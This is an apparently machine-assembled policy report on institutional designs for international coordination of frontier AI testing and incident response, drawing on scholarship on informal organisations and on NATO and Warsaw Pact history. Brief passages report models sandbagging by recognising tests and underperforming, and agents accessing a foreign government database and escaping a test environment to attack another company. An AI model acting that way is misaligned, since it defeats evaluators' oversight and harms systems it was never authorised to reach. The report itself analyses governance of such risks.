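# Consultative Forums and Permanent Secretariats for International Coordination of Frontier AI Testing and Incident Response

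## What states are trying to coordinate, and where their interests differ

Governments that coordinate frontier AI testing and incident response try to examine the most capable AI models together, share what they learn, and warn one another when a system does damage. They can organise this work in two main ways. In a consultative forum, national officials meet repeatedly but have no shared staff between meetings. A permanent secretariat is an international staff that serves all the members between meetings and answers to them jointly. Widespread diplomatic attention to AI is recent. Five delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate four years ago, while 128 of the 194 speeches in September 2026 touched on it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

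### Models, tests and incidents

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. Many leading companies keep the file on their own servers and sell access. Others publish it online for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Either kind can be the core of an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on real computer systems, often without a person approving each step.

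An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some evaluations are like exams, with fixed questions and a score. Others are closer to experiments, such as uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, places uplift studies among the most urgent work on biological and chemical weapons. It also describes a problem that has become serious for testers: some models can now tell a test from ordinary use and may then show less than they are capable of, which researchers call sandbagging. A tester who can reach the model only through the interface that paying customers use is badly placed to notice this.

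This is one reason testers want pre-deployment access, meaning permission for an outsider to examine a model before its public release. The other is that a warning after the release comes late. The outsider is often an AI safety institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, whatever its official name. Japan and South Korea each have an AI Safety Institute, Britain has an AI Security Institute, and the European Union's AI Office does some of the same work. An institute designs tests, runs them on models that developers give it access to, and reports to its own government. Most have no power to stop a release, though the AI Office has more authority because it enforces EU law.

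An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits. The second condition matters because an agent can enter a system without authorisation and leave no damage that anyone notices for weeks.

### Why one government cannot do the work alone

The companies that build frontier models are based in a few countries, mainly the United States and China, but have customers nearly everywhere. A government with a developer on its territory can summon the company, legislate, or bargain for access. Other governments have to ask for access, and may not learn what a new model can do until it is released to the public.

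AI agents make the mismatch worse. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics, one of several cross-border incidents that year, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI the same day. In a case like this, the developer has the records of what the agent did and the victim has the records of what it accessed, each under a different legal system, so neither can reconstruct the event from its own records.

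Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability, and warn that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that nobody can recall a model once it is released. So a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed American model in spring could be available for download by the following spring, from a developer in another country. Other governments have the months in between to prepare, provided somebody tells them what the testers found.

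If the United States tested its own companies' models and published the results, that would cover a good deal, since so many of the leading developers are American. But it would leave out Chinese models before their release, and other governments would have to trust the findings of a state with a large commercial stake in them.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that coalitions usually deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries do, and that research on managing those risks often benefits rivals too, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. These are the views of people who chose to attend a conference on cooperation, so they would be expected to favor it. But they also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where a developer skipped a known precaution, better liaison between governments would have helped only if it also put pressure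 on the developer.

### Testing, sharing and responding

"Coordination" here covers testing models, sharing information and responding to incidents. These tasks differ widely in how quickly they must be done and how much of the material is secret.

The developer's release schedule determines when testing happens. Testers may have only weeks with a model, or less, so staff, computing power and test questions have to be ready when the model is. Nearly everything involved is sensitive. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like a copy of the unreleased model, and the test questions lose their value if they leak into the next model's training data. Some of the results are also dangerous, since a detailed finding that a model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen could help a novice carry out that step.

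Sharing information is mostly slower and more open. Specialists take months or years to agree on how to measure a danger, or on how much of it should cause concern, and little harm results if the discussion waits for the next meeting. They can publish most of what they agree on, except for things like working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards or lists of unrepaired software flaws. The second exception is no longer small. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent. Attackers could use a list of such flaws to break in until the software's owners have repaired them.

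Governments have to respond to an incident within hours or days. Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Security Council that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The figure is Microsoft's own, and the company sells security products, but even if the true figure were ten times larger, a group that meets twice a year would be too slow to help. Secrecy also makes coordination difficult, because a warning is useful only if it includes what the agent attacked and how, which the victim and the developer would prefer to keep quiet. In the first hours, the government sending the warning may not know whether the incident was an accident, a crime, or the work of another state.

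A government can therefore support doing one of these jobs jointly while resisting another, and the main states' public statements suggest that several of them do.

### The United States and China

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the time of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi asked for closer communication and coordination to prevent AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to the official text in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

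It is hard to tell how much Trump and Xi agreed on, and the available accounts are a weak basis for an institution. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, but the ministry's account describes no mechanism. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Washington had not yet published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

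The American position has been steady all year. In February Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission to the UN, said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She added that it would support like-minded countries working together to encourage AI development in line with shared values, as Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* reports. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Trump told the General Assembly the same month that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead.

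These officials say each time that they reject authority above their own, but they do not reject contact with other governments. That September, the same administration agreed with China on an incident channel, a direct line for one government to alert the other to a serious event. An American negotiator could, without contradiction, accept such a line and shared technical work with friendly countries while refusing any body with a say over American companies.

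Chinese officials want the UN at the centre. Fu Cong, China's ambassador there, called it "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in 2024 (Oneindia, *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*). In July 2026 Xi argued for shared governance rules and technical standards, and his government has also promoted a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In September Fu told the Security Council that the opposing position served some major powers' attempt to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

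That accusation has much to do with chips. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected. In 2024 Fu had used a UN resolution on AI as an occasion to demand that the United States end its restrictions on investment in the Chinese industry. American officials have grounds to suspect that China is calling for common rules partly to obtain technology or to slow the leader, and Chinese officials have reason to think the United States is refusing partly to keep its lead. Both suspicions are probably partly right, but neither implies that the stated worry about safety is fake.

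Neither government seems likely to let the other's officials test an unreleased model while the chip dispute continues. Incident warnings reveal much less, which may be why the two governments agreed on those first.

Relations at the UN were easier two years earlier. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution, an American text that China and 122 other countries co-sponsored, and a few months later it adopted a Chinese one. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* notes that both passed by consensus. Neither resolution was binding or created a body, and the recorded votes began once states had bodies to disagree about.

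### The United Nations vote of November 2026

The General Assembly created two such bodies in a single 2025 resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese, from more than 2,600 candidates to serve three-year terms. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the American objection as strong. The panel assesses existing research in an annual report and does not test models itself. It published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before the Dialogue first met in Geneva. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*,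 Finlay (2026) explains that the panel builds the evidence and governments use the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policy. Finlay, who co-led a session in Geneva, also proposes linking the panel to the institutes that test models, which have their own network. The panel can publish faster than its annual cycle. By September it had released a brief on how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company, though this came about two months too late to serve as a warning.

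On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. Brazil, India and China voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft affirms a central role for the UN in discussion of AI, opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, and supports wider access for developing nations. It does not cover military uses. The draft then went to the full Assembly for a vote in December.

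The number of abstentions is uncertain, though the difference does not affect the result. The Russian reports give 42. EconoTimes, citing the UN press release, gives 47, but it also gives 47 for a trade resolution in the same batch, so it may have copied the figure by mistake.

The 57 took different positions and were not a bloc against international work on AI. The American delegate complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. In February, the European and Asian allies of the United States had voted for the panel, against American wishes. Russian diplomats described the Western objections in November as pretexts for delay, which fits the American position better than the others.

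Britain said in a short statement that the vote showed the text had no consensus behind it. The government's spending is more informative. It runs one of the larger testing institutes and funds an international report on the state of AI safety, which Finlay counts among the efforts that the Geneva meeting should pull together. Britain has many testers but few frontier developers under its control, so it depends on foreign companies for systems to test. It would seem to gain most from a small group of competent institutes with good access, and little from a slow, universal process.

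Speaking for the European Union, Ireland objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun. The objection was about procedure, and these governments otherwise take a fairly ambitious view of what international bodies may take up. France, for example, called the September meeting of the Security Council, arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The EU also has a binding law, the AI Act, which applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. To enforce it, officials need technical evidence about models built elsewhere, so shared test results are more useful to them than to a government without such a law.

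Most states have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 members, most of them in the Global South, had no part in seven major initiatives on AI governance. Their delegates ask mostly for access and a voice, and less for testing. Cuba's delegate said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and in setting the rules for it. Mexico voted in favour but asked the sponsors to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Meetings are not cheap for a small foreign ministry, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a proper part in the second Dialogue.

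Australia's experience in September suggests that such states also have a stake in incident response, whether or not they ask for it. An AI agent can do harm in a country that has no developers, and governments without their own institute benefit most from warnings by others.

Nearly all of these governments, including the American one, already send officials to meetings about AI. A permanent staff could keep tests ready between model releases and answer calls about incidents at night. It would also need a budget and access to closely guarded government and company secrets, and it would have to serve members who suspect each other of using safety as a pretext for gaining an advantage. What would such a staff add to the meetings, and would that justify these demands?

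## Forum, secretariat and the forms between them

Governments can hire staff to support a series of meetings without signing a treaty, or sign a treaty without hiring any staff. People debating whether AI needs an international body may therefore have different institutions in mind, such as a regulator or a small office that arranges meetings. Political scientists have tried to distinguish these forms. Their definitions fit AI diplomacy imperfectly, but it is useful to know where they don't fit.

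### The informal organisation and its opposite

Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states that share explicit expectations without a formal treaty, and that meet regularly without a secretariat or similar standing arrangement. Examples include the G20 and the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative has no legal status, staff or headquarters. The opposite type is the formal intergovernmental organisation, such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also has at least three member states, but they have signed a treaty, and an independent staff organises their regular meetings.

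No court enforces the promises that members of an informal organisation make to each other, so it matters who makes them. Vabulas and Snidal count a group as an informal organisation only if heads of government, ministers, ambassadors or people of similar authority regularly take part. Their definition includes groups of central bank governors but not groups of banking supervisors, who settle technical details.

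The shared expectations can appear in a communiqué, a memorandum of understanding or a website. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011), also accepted unspoken understandings. Meetings need no fixed timetable, but the members must expect to meet again. *Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) excludes conference series because the people who attend are guests at a discussion, not members.

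Much of governments' current cooperation on AI would fail at least one of these conditions. A network of AI safety institutes would probably fail the condition on rank, because the officials who test models are mostly technical staff. The American-Chinese incident channel has two parties, and the 2020 definition requires at least three, although the 2011 and 2013 versions allowed two. The UN created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Vabulas and Snidal now count only groups that stand alone from existing organisations.

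The consultative forum and the permanent secretariat that governments are considering for AI are therefore looser categories. Officials of any rank can meet in a forum, and either form can exist with or without a treaty.

### A scale with more than one dimension

In their 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal arrange eleven kinds of cooperation from the least formal to the most. In the first, states have no organisation and each looks after itself. Next come unspoken norms, explicit but loose agreements, consultations that aim at a formal agreement, such as the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and conference series such as the Earth Summit. Informal organisations are sixth. They are followed by treaties whose parties meet only for a limited time, informal groups inside a formal organisation, and that organisation's official committees. Full formal organisations such as the World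 Trade Organization (WTO) are tenth, and the European Union is last because it can make rules and enforce them centrally.

Vabulas and Snidal warn that the order of formality is imprecise, and their own examples show why. The G8, a group of large industrial states, ranks as more formal than a conference series, yet it has no independent secretariat, while a conference series typically borrows one. If staffing were the only criterion, the order might well be reversed.

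A government designing an AI body makes at least five choices: whether to sign a binding treaty, whether to employ a standing staff, how much authority to delegate, how members will make decisions, and how many states to let in. These choices don't really amount to picking a point on this scale.

### Five choices that vary separately

Governments can create a permanent secretariat without a treaty, or a treaty without a secretariat. The clearest evidence is the history of informal organisations that later became more formal. Vabulas and Snidal identified 149 informal organisations, of which 36 had become more formal by 2017. Of those 36, 21 added a permanent secretariat but no treaty, four adopted a treaty but no secretariat, and only 11 did both, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. So when governments wanted more than meetings, they usually set up a staff without adopting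 a treaty. An American administration that refuses any treaty on AI could still help pay for a small office.

More rarely, a forum has a basis in treaty law but no secretariat of its own. This has been true since 2009 of the Eurogroup, in which the finance ministers of countries that use the euro meet.

"Treaty" can also mean either an agreement that creates an organisation or one that only commits states to particular conduct. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the set of trade rules that preceded the WTO, was of the second kind. According to Vabulas and Snidal, it ran for 47 years without a secretariat of its own, using structures borrowed from a trade organisation that governments had planned in 1947. By the end it had 123 members. Governments could similarly bind themselves to report serious AI incidents and leave the reporting to their own ministries.

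Permanent secretariats vary widely in size. Vabulas and Snidal found in 2011 that one North Atlantic fisheries organisation had nine full-time workers and an Atlantic tuna commission had 27, while the UN system employed thousands. Nine people could keep records and prepare meetings on AI, but they could not examine a frontier model in the few weeks before its release, even if their charter allowed it.

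States delegate when they give a body authority to act without asking them each time. Every formal secretariat has some of this authority, even if it can only call meetings or make small spending decisions. But having staff does not always mean having authority. The Global Forum on Migration and Development, an informal organisation, has a support unit in Geneva that handles administration and logistics for the country in the chair, and makes no policy. States can also delegate authority without creating a permanent staff. Vabulas and Snidal noted in 2011 that countries that take turns hosting a summit often demand more discretion over the agenda of their own meeting. They added that members can keep a secretariat dependent by making it temporary. Lending staff to an AI body only "for the first two years" could have this effect.

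Decision rules are harder to observe because what members do drifts from the written rule. The UN General Assembly adopted its 2024 AI resolutions by consensus, but its committee put the Russian draft of November 2026 to a vote, even though the founding treaty and the staff were the same. Consensus in the Assembly was a practice that lasted only while nobody objected strongly enough. Under a consensus rule, where a decision passes only if no member objects, any state that voted against the draft could have stopped it.

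In *Informal Governance in World Politics*, Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker cite research showing that WTO negotiators depart substantially from the procedures in its treaty. They add that informal institutions rarely grant voting rights, which leaves powerful members freer to set the agenda and use their power in bargaining. Some forums hardly need a decision rule. Each supporter of the Proliferation Security Initiative decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise, and no larger body makes judgements for the whole group. This might be enough for joint AI testing, since two institutes can examine a model together while the others stay out, but it would not settle which results all the members should accept.

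Breadth of membership is the least free to vary of the five. Vabulas and Snidal find that informal organisations average 24 members and formal ones 37, and that only 4 per cent of informal organisations have more than 100 members, compared with 13 per cent of formal ones. They attribute this partly to informal organisations' lack of staff, since coordinating many governments is a lot of work. Size still varies widely within each group. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, was on their 2011 list of informal organisations with 131 members, and many formal organisations are small. States must remain the primary members of an informal organisation, but companies may attend as observers or even join, so AI developers could take part.

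### Borrowed staff and other hard cases

Vabulas and Snidal decide whether an organisation has a secretariat by looking at who employs the staff and on what terms. They no longer count an organisation as informal if it has a named secretariat with its own premises and a permanent address, or if it hires permanent staff itself rather than using people lent by member governments. An informal organisation may still receive administrative help from an outside organisation or a member state, provided that the agreement is temporary, even if renewable, and that the helpers assist without controlling anything.

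The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, is a hard case for this rule. It dates from 1989 and is based at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a formal organisation of mostly rich countries. Vabulas and Snidal still put it on their 2011 list of informal organisations, which makes sense if the OECD only houses and supplies the group. The people who work there on the group's business all year could reasonably be called a secretariat, but "hosted secretariat" is the better term for a standing staff that an existing organisation or one member state houses and often pays for.

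The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is even harder to classify. It has a permanent secretariat in Switzerland and does some research of its own, so it fails the test of having no staff. But its conclusions have no legal force. Its members agree on standards and recommend good practice, which each national authority carries out through its own laws. Vabulas and Snidal included it in 2011 because its main function was still to be a forum for its members, though they admitted that it did not match the ideal type. Its combination of a technical committee, a modest staff and standards that only national authorities can enforce resembles what many people seem to want for AI testing.

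Two arrangements for controlling exports have even fewer staff. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime meet regularly and apply a common export policy to a detailed list of missiles, equipment and software. Vabulas and Snidal use it as their leading example of an informal organisation, because its members have signed no treaty and accept no legal obligation. Informal agreements can evidently be exact, so governments could draw up an equally detailed list of dangerous AI capabilities to test for without signing a treaty or employing anyone.

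The Australia Group, which had 40 members in 2011, does similar work on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Australia and France host its annual plenary meetings, which gives them administrative work but no permanent authority over the other members. Everyone can easily end up sending their messages to such a host. A host that only receives and forwards those messages for the group is a point of contact.

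### What each form may do without asking

Given these cases, it seems more useful to sort the forms of support by what each one permits than by number of staff, since a government department may lend an informal group more people than a small independent secretariat employs. Most of the examples below come from Vabulas and Snidal. The permissions are typical, but any founding document could widen or narrow them.

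| Form | Who does the work | What it may do without asking the members | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating chair | One member government, for a limited term | Arrange and run the meetings, propose the agenda | G20 |
| National host or point of contact | The same one or two governments each time | Host meetings, receive and forward messages | Australia Group (as host) |
| Network coordinator | One member institution, on behalf of the others | Convene working groups and follow up agreed tasks | The network of AI safety institutes |
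| Hosted secretariat | Staff whom another organisation or a member state houses | Prepare papers and meetings, within the terms of the hosting agreement | Support unit of the Global Forum on Migration and Development |
| Independent secretariat | Staff whom the organisation employs itself | Assign work, manage the budget, arrange meetings | Indian Ocean Rim Association |
| Inspectorate | Staff with a right to check what members do | Carry out agreed checks and report the findings, including unwelcome ones | International Atomic Energy Agency |

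Some bodies fall between a forum and a permanent secretariat. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, for example, has what Vabulas and Snidal call a virtual secretariat, which can organise meetings but do no more.

The largest step in the table is between an independent secretariat and an inspectorate. A secretariat can do much of its work using documents that its members choose to send. An inspectorate also needs access to things that a member would sometimes prefer to keep private, so governments have to grant its staff authority and then continue to let them in. For AI, that would mean access to a developer's unreleased model or to its records of an incident. Someone could want a secretariat for AI and firmly oppose an inspectorate, and American officials who object to "global governance" may have the inspectorate in mind.

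Even without a secretariat, a point of contact can forward a government's alert at any hour, but it cannot decide that an alert is needed when the government concerned has stayed silent. A secretariat could do that only if the members had expressly allowed it.

### How common informal organisations are

Informal organisations have multiplied since the 1980s, while the growth of formal ones has slowed almost to a stop. Published counts all show this trend but give different numbers, mostly because the researchers count different things.

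Using Vabulas and Snidal's definition, Westerwinter and colleagues counted 28 informal organisations in 1990 and 82 in 2014. The number of formal organisations grew by only about 7 per cent over the same period, from 313 in 1990. That would make informal organisations roughly a fifth of the total in 2014.

Charles Roger and Sam Rowan use a simpler rule and get a larger share. They count an organisation as informal if states founded it with a non-binding instrument, however large its secretariat. In *Analyzing International Organizations*, Roger and Rowan (2020) had membership data on 217 such bodies and estimated that informal organisations made up about a third of all active international organisations by 2005. The published version, Roger and Rowan (2021), raised the number of bodies to 260, and Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, again put the share at one-third.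 Much of the difference between a fifth and a third probably comes from bodies that have a staff but no treaty, which Vabulas and Snidal do not count as purely informal.

The data on formal organisations have problems too. The usual source is Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, an academic dataset of state memberships that runs to 2014. To qualify, an organisation needs a treaty, a secretariat or something like it, and at least three member states. Roger and Rowan concluded that the dataset mistakenly included as many as 30 informal bodies, among them the GATT. They counted these as informal instead, which widens the gap between their estimate of the informal share and other estimates.

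It is hard to say whether the trend has continued. *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership* (Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2025) extends the data on formal organisations to 2023, but the counts of informal ones all end before the current wave of AI diplomacy. Roger and Rowan's original membership data end in 2010, Westerwinter and colleagues' figures in 2014, and Vabulas and Snidal's in 2017.

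How strongly informality appears to be linked to security policy, where AI incidents partly belong, also depends on how researchers classify organisations. Vabulas and Snidal assign each organisation one main subject, and classify 32 per cent of informal organisations under security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. Westerwinter and colleagues allow several subjects per organisation and find that 60 per cent of informal organisations deal with security. The 32 per cent figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Vabulas and Snidal put groups that handle security along with many other subjects in the "political" category.

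Neither figure covers networks of technical officials, which are the closest parallel to the AI safety institutes. Westerwinter and colleagues cite a separate count, which found that 15 existed before 1990 and 116 have been created since. Their own data also include initiatives that states run with companies and campaign groups. The number of these rose from 74 in 1990 to 559 in 2014, but few deal with security, so they are a weak precedent for a body in which governments and AI developers would share dangerous findings.

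Informal organisations also last longer than one might expect. Of the 149 that Vabulas and Snidal found, 94 were still purely informal in 2017, with an average age of 19 years, and only 19 had died without a replacement. That is 13 per cent, against 34 per cent of the formal organisations created between 1815 and 2015. Vabulas and Snidal advise caution, because informal organisations are generally younger and have had less time to fail. They also record an organisation as dead only after ten years without activity, so a forum that has met once in the past decade still counts as alive. With a five-year limit, the death rate rises to 18 per cent. Finally, they admit that well-established groups are easier to find, so short-lived forums may be missing from the data, which would make the recorded death rate too low.

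Governments that plan to start with meetings and add a treaty and a secretariat later may have a long wait. Informal organisations that ended up with both took more than 20 years on average. That average covers 11 cases and is inflated by one of them. The states of the Americas took 122 years to turn their meetings into the Organization of American States, which alone would add about 11 years to the average. Without that case, the typical wait may be closer to a decade, which is still long by the standards of frontier AI. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that has become informal. Formal organisations do close, but governments that give an AI forum both a treaty and a staff should probably not count on turning it back into a forum.

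## Whether institutions hold allies together: the evidence from alliances

An informal organisation can survive for decades while its members largely ignore one another, so survival is a poor measure of what a staff would add. A better measure is cohesion, the degree to which members consult before acting, keep their commitments under strain and stay in the arrangement. Military alliances provide a long record for testing whether a staff improves cohesion, because governments have run them with large staffs, small staffs and none, and have sometimes had to decide quickly whether to take a serious risk for each other.

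### What counts as holding together

Almost any contact between governments can pass for consultation, so the test needs a strict standard. A committee of three foreign ministers supplied one in a 1956 report to the members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). The report defines consultation as discussing a problem together while governments are still forming their policies. Telling allies about a decision afterwards doesn't count, and neither does asking them to support it. The ministers wrote that, at the very least, no member should act without knowing what the others think.

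Keeping a commitment shows cohesion only when a member would rather break it, because a government that already wanted to do what the commitment requires would have done it without an alliance. Staying in the alliance is the easiest of the three to observe and probably the least informative, since a member can stay and obstruct everything, or stay because leaving would be dangerous.

A shared threat may also lead members to do all of this without an institution's help. The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory*, an essay from the mid-1990s, points out that the Western coalition against imperial Germany had collapsed by 1920, and that the Soviet-American partnership of the Second World War lasted only a few months after victory. The three ministers had the same worry, and asked whether sovereign states could hold together at all "without the common binding force of fear". Dominance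 by one member can have a similar effect, because the others may consult, comply and stay whether they want to or not. Alliances with large staffs have often also faced a shared threat and had a dominant member, which makes it hard to tell what the staff contributed.

### NATO's staff and the Suez crisis

NATO's founding treaty of 1949 set up only one body, the North Atlantic Council, in which all the members sit. According to Wallander's *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (2000), NATO gained joint civilian and military staffs only after North Korea's attack on the South had overcome governments' reluctance to build up their forces. The members opened a military headquarters in Europe, SHAPE, in 1951 and had a civilian staff under a secretary general by 1952.

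Four years later Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after its government nationalised the Suez Canal. Britain and France did not consult the Council first, and they kept the plan from the United States. NATO had a common enemy, a dominant member and a standing staff at the time, but evidently these were not enough to make two of its largest members consult the others. Both countries stayed in NATO, though, and neither broke its promise to defend the other members, since the attack had nothing to do with the defence of a member.

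The members had appointed the committee in May 1956, months before the attack. Its three ministers were Halvard Lange of Norway, Gaetano Martino of Italy and Lester Pearson of Canada, according to NATO's *The Committee of Three* (2005). They had prepared most of the report by September, and wrote that later events had only strengthened their view.

They recommended that members tell the Council about anything that significantly affected the alliance, and consult before adopting a firm policy on such matters unless consultation was obviously impossible. They also said that governments should take account of their allies' views even where the Council had reached no consensus, and that a government that went against a consensus should explain why to the others.

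The ministers also wanted the secretary general to chair all the Council's meetings, including those that foreign ministers attended, and to propose subjects for discussion. He could offer to help quarrelling members at any time, but would need their consent to start a formal mediation. Each year he would report on the alliance's political problems and on how far governments had consulted one another. Political advisers from the national delegations would prepare the Council's discussions in a new committee chaired by a member of the international staff. The ministers warned that the staff could not do all this unless governments gave it more money and people.

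The annual review is probably the most useful of these ideas for AI. In a forum without staff, nobody has the job of recording that a government skipped a consultation, and its partners may be more comfortable saying nothing. A few officials could keep that record without any power to inspect or punish.

Yet the ministers did not think the machinery was the main problem. They wrote that "structural changes are not needed" and that it was up to governments to use what they had. Smaller allies gain most when larger ones have to consult, so I would expect ministers from Norway, Italy and Canada to favour strong common machinery if anyone did. That makes their doubts more convincing.

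The Council approved the recommendations that December and asked the secretary general to report on whether governments complied. The British Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told MPs that he hoped consultation would improve considerably, according to UK Parliament's *Council Meeting*. He added that emergencies might make it impossible, and that national governments were ultimately responsible for their own interests. Britain had just failed to consult its allies, and these exceptions left it free to decide when to do so again.

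NATO's *Report of the Committee of Three* credits the ministers with a "resounding impact", but the record of the next two years is more mixed. When the United States and Britain sent troops to Lebanon and Jordan in 1958, they told their allies beforehand. A later NATO report, reproduced in *Non-Military Cooperation*, notes that several allies expressed no opinion, and that the committee had not dealt with consultations that fail because the people consulted stay silent. The consultation was better than over Suez but fell short of the committee's own standard. NATO had at least begun to review how its members consulted each other. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram from the Delegation at the North Atlantic Council Ministerial Meeting* records that ministers discussed an interim report on political consultation that December, and that another might follow in April.

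NATO's members were more likely to stay. France withdrew from joint military planning in 1966 but remained in the alliance. Wallander also credits membership with helping to keep disputes between Greece and Turkey from becoming full-scale war.

### The Warsaw Pact and the fear of central organs

The Soviet Union and its European allies founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955. Its highest body, the Political Consultative Committee, met irregularly, and a Soviet officer commanded the joint forces. By the mid-1960s Soviet leaders were pressing for closer military integration. According to Dumitru's *Romania and the Communist Bloc 1964-1968*, the Romanian delegation to a meeting of chiefs of staff in Moscow in February 1966 asked for changes to the rules of the joint command, so that the command would match the treaty's terms and original purpose.

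A document in the Wilson Center archive records that the Romanians wanted the members to settle the principles first. Governments would then approve a statute defining the command's powers, and its organs would be created only after that. In March 1968 the Political Consultative Committee gave the defence ministers six months to produce proposals.

In August 1968, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, a member of the Warsaw Pact, to stop its political reforms. Albania and Romania took no part. Albania left the Pact less than a month later, partly because of the invasion, according to *Warsaw Pact*. Albania had sided with China years earlier and bordered no other member, so leaving was much safer for it than it would have been for Hungary or Poland.

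The reforms went ahead at a meeting in Budapest on 17 March 1969. The delegations voted on principles for the joint forces and for a new committee of defence ministers, according to the Wilson Center's *Stenographic Transcript of the Meeting of the Political Consultative Committee* (1969). Western analysts differed greatly on what the changes meant, according to the CIA's *The Changing Shape and Mission of the Warsaw Pact* (1970). On one reading in that report, Soviet leaders wanted direct command over all the important parts of the East European armies, mainly to secure their political control of the region and, in Romania's case, to extend it. The new committee may also have given the smaller members one more place to object.

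Romania kept objecting. In November 1978 the Warsaw Pact's commander-in-chief, Viktor Kulikov, asked the leaders for higher military spending, and all of them agreed except Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania, according to minutes that a Romanian ambassador, Vasile Sandru, took in Moscow. The meeting still ended with a "unanimous" statement. According to NATO's *Meeting of the Warsaw Pact Political Consultative Committee* (1979), within days the other members published a statement on the Middle East without Romania, and Ceaușescu revealed his differences with Moscow in a broadcast speech. Polish officials privately said his ideas differed fundamentally from the other leaders' on most issues, according to a Wilson Center publication.

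Romania stayed in the Warsaw Pact and argued at its meetings, but ten years of additional institutions did not bring its leaders any closer to those of the other members. Soviet power explains Romania's continued membership much better than the Pact's institutions do. Once that power weakened, the revolutions of 1989 removed the governments that had depended on it, and in February 1991 ministers from the six remaining members declared the Pact at an end.

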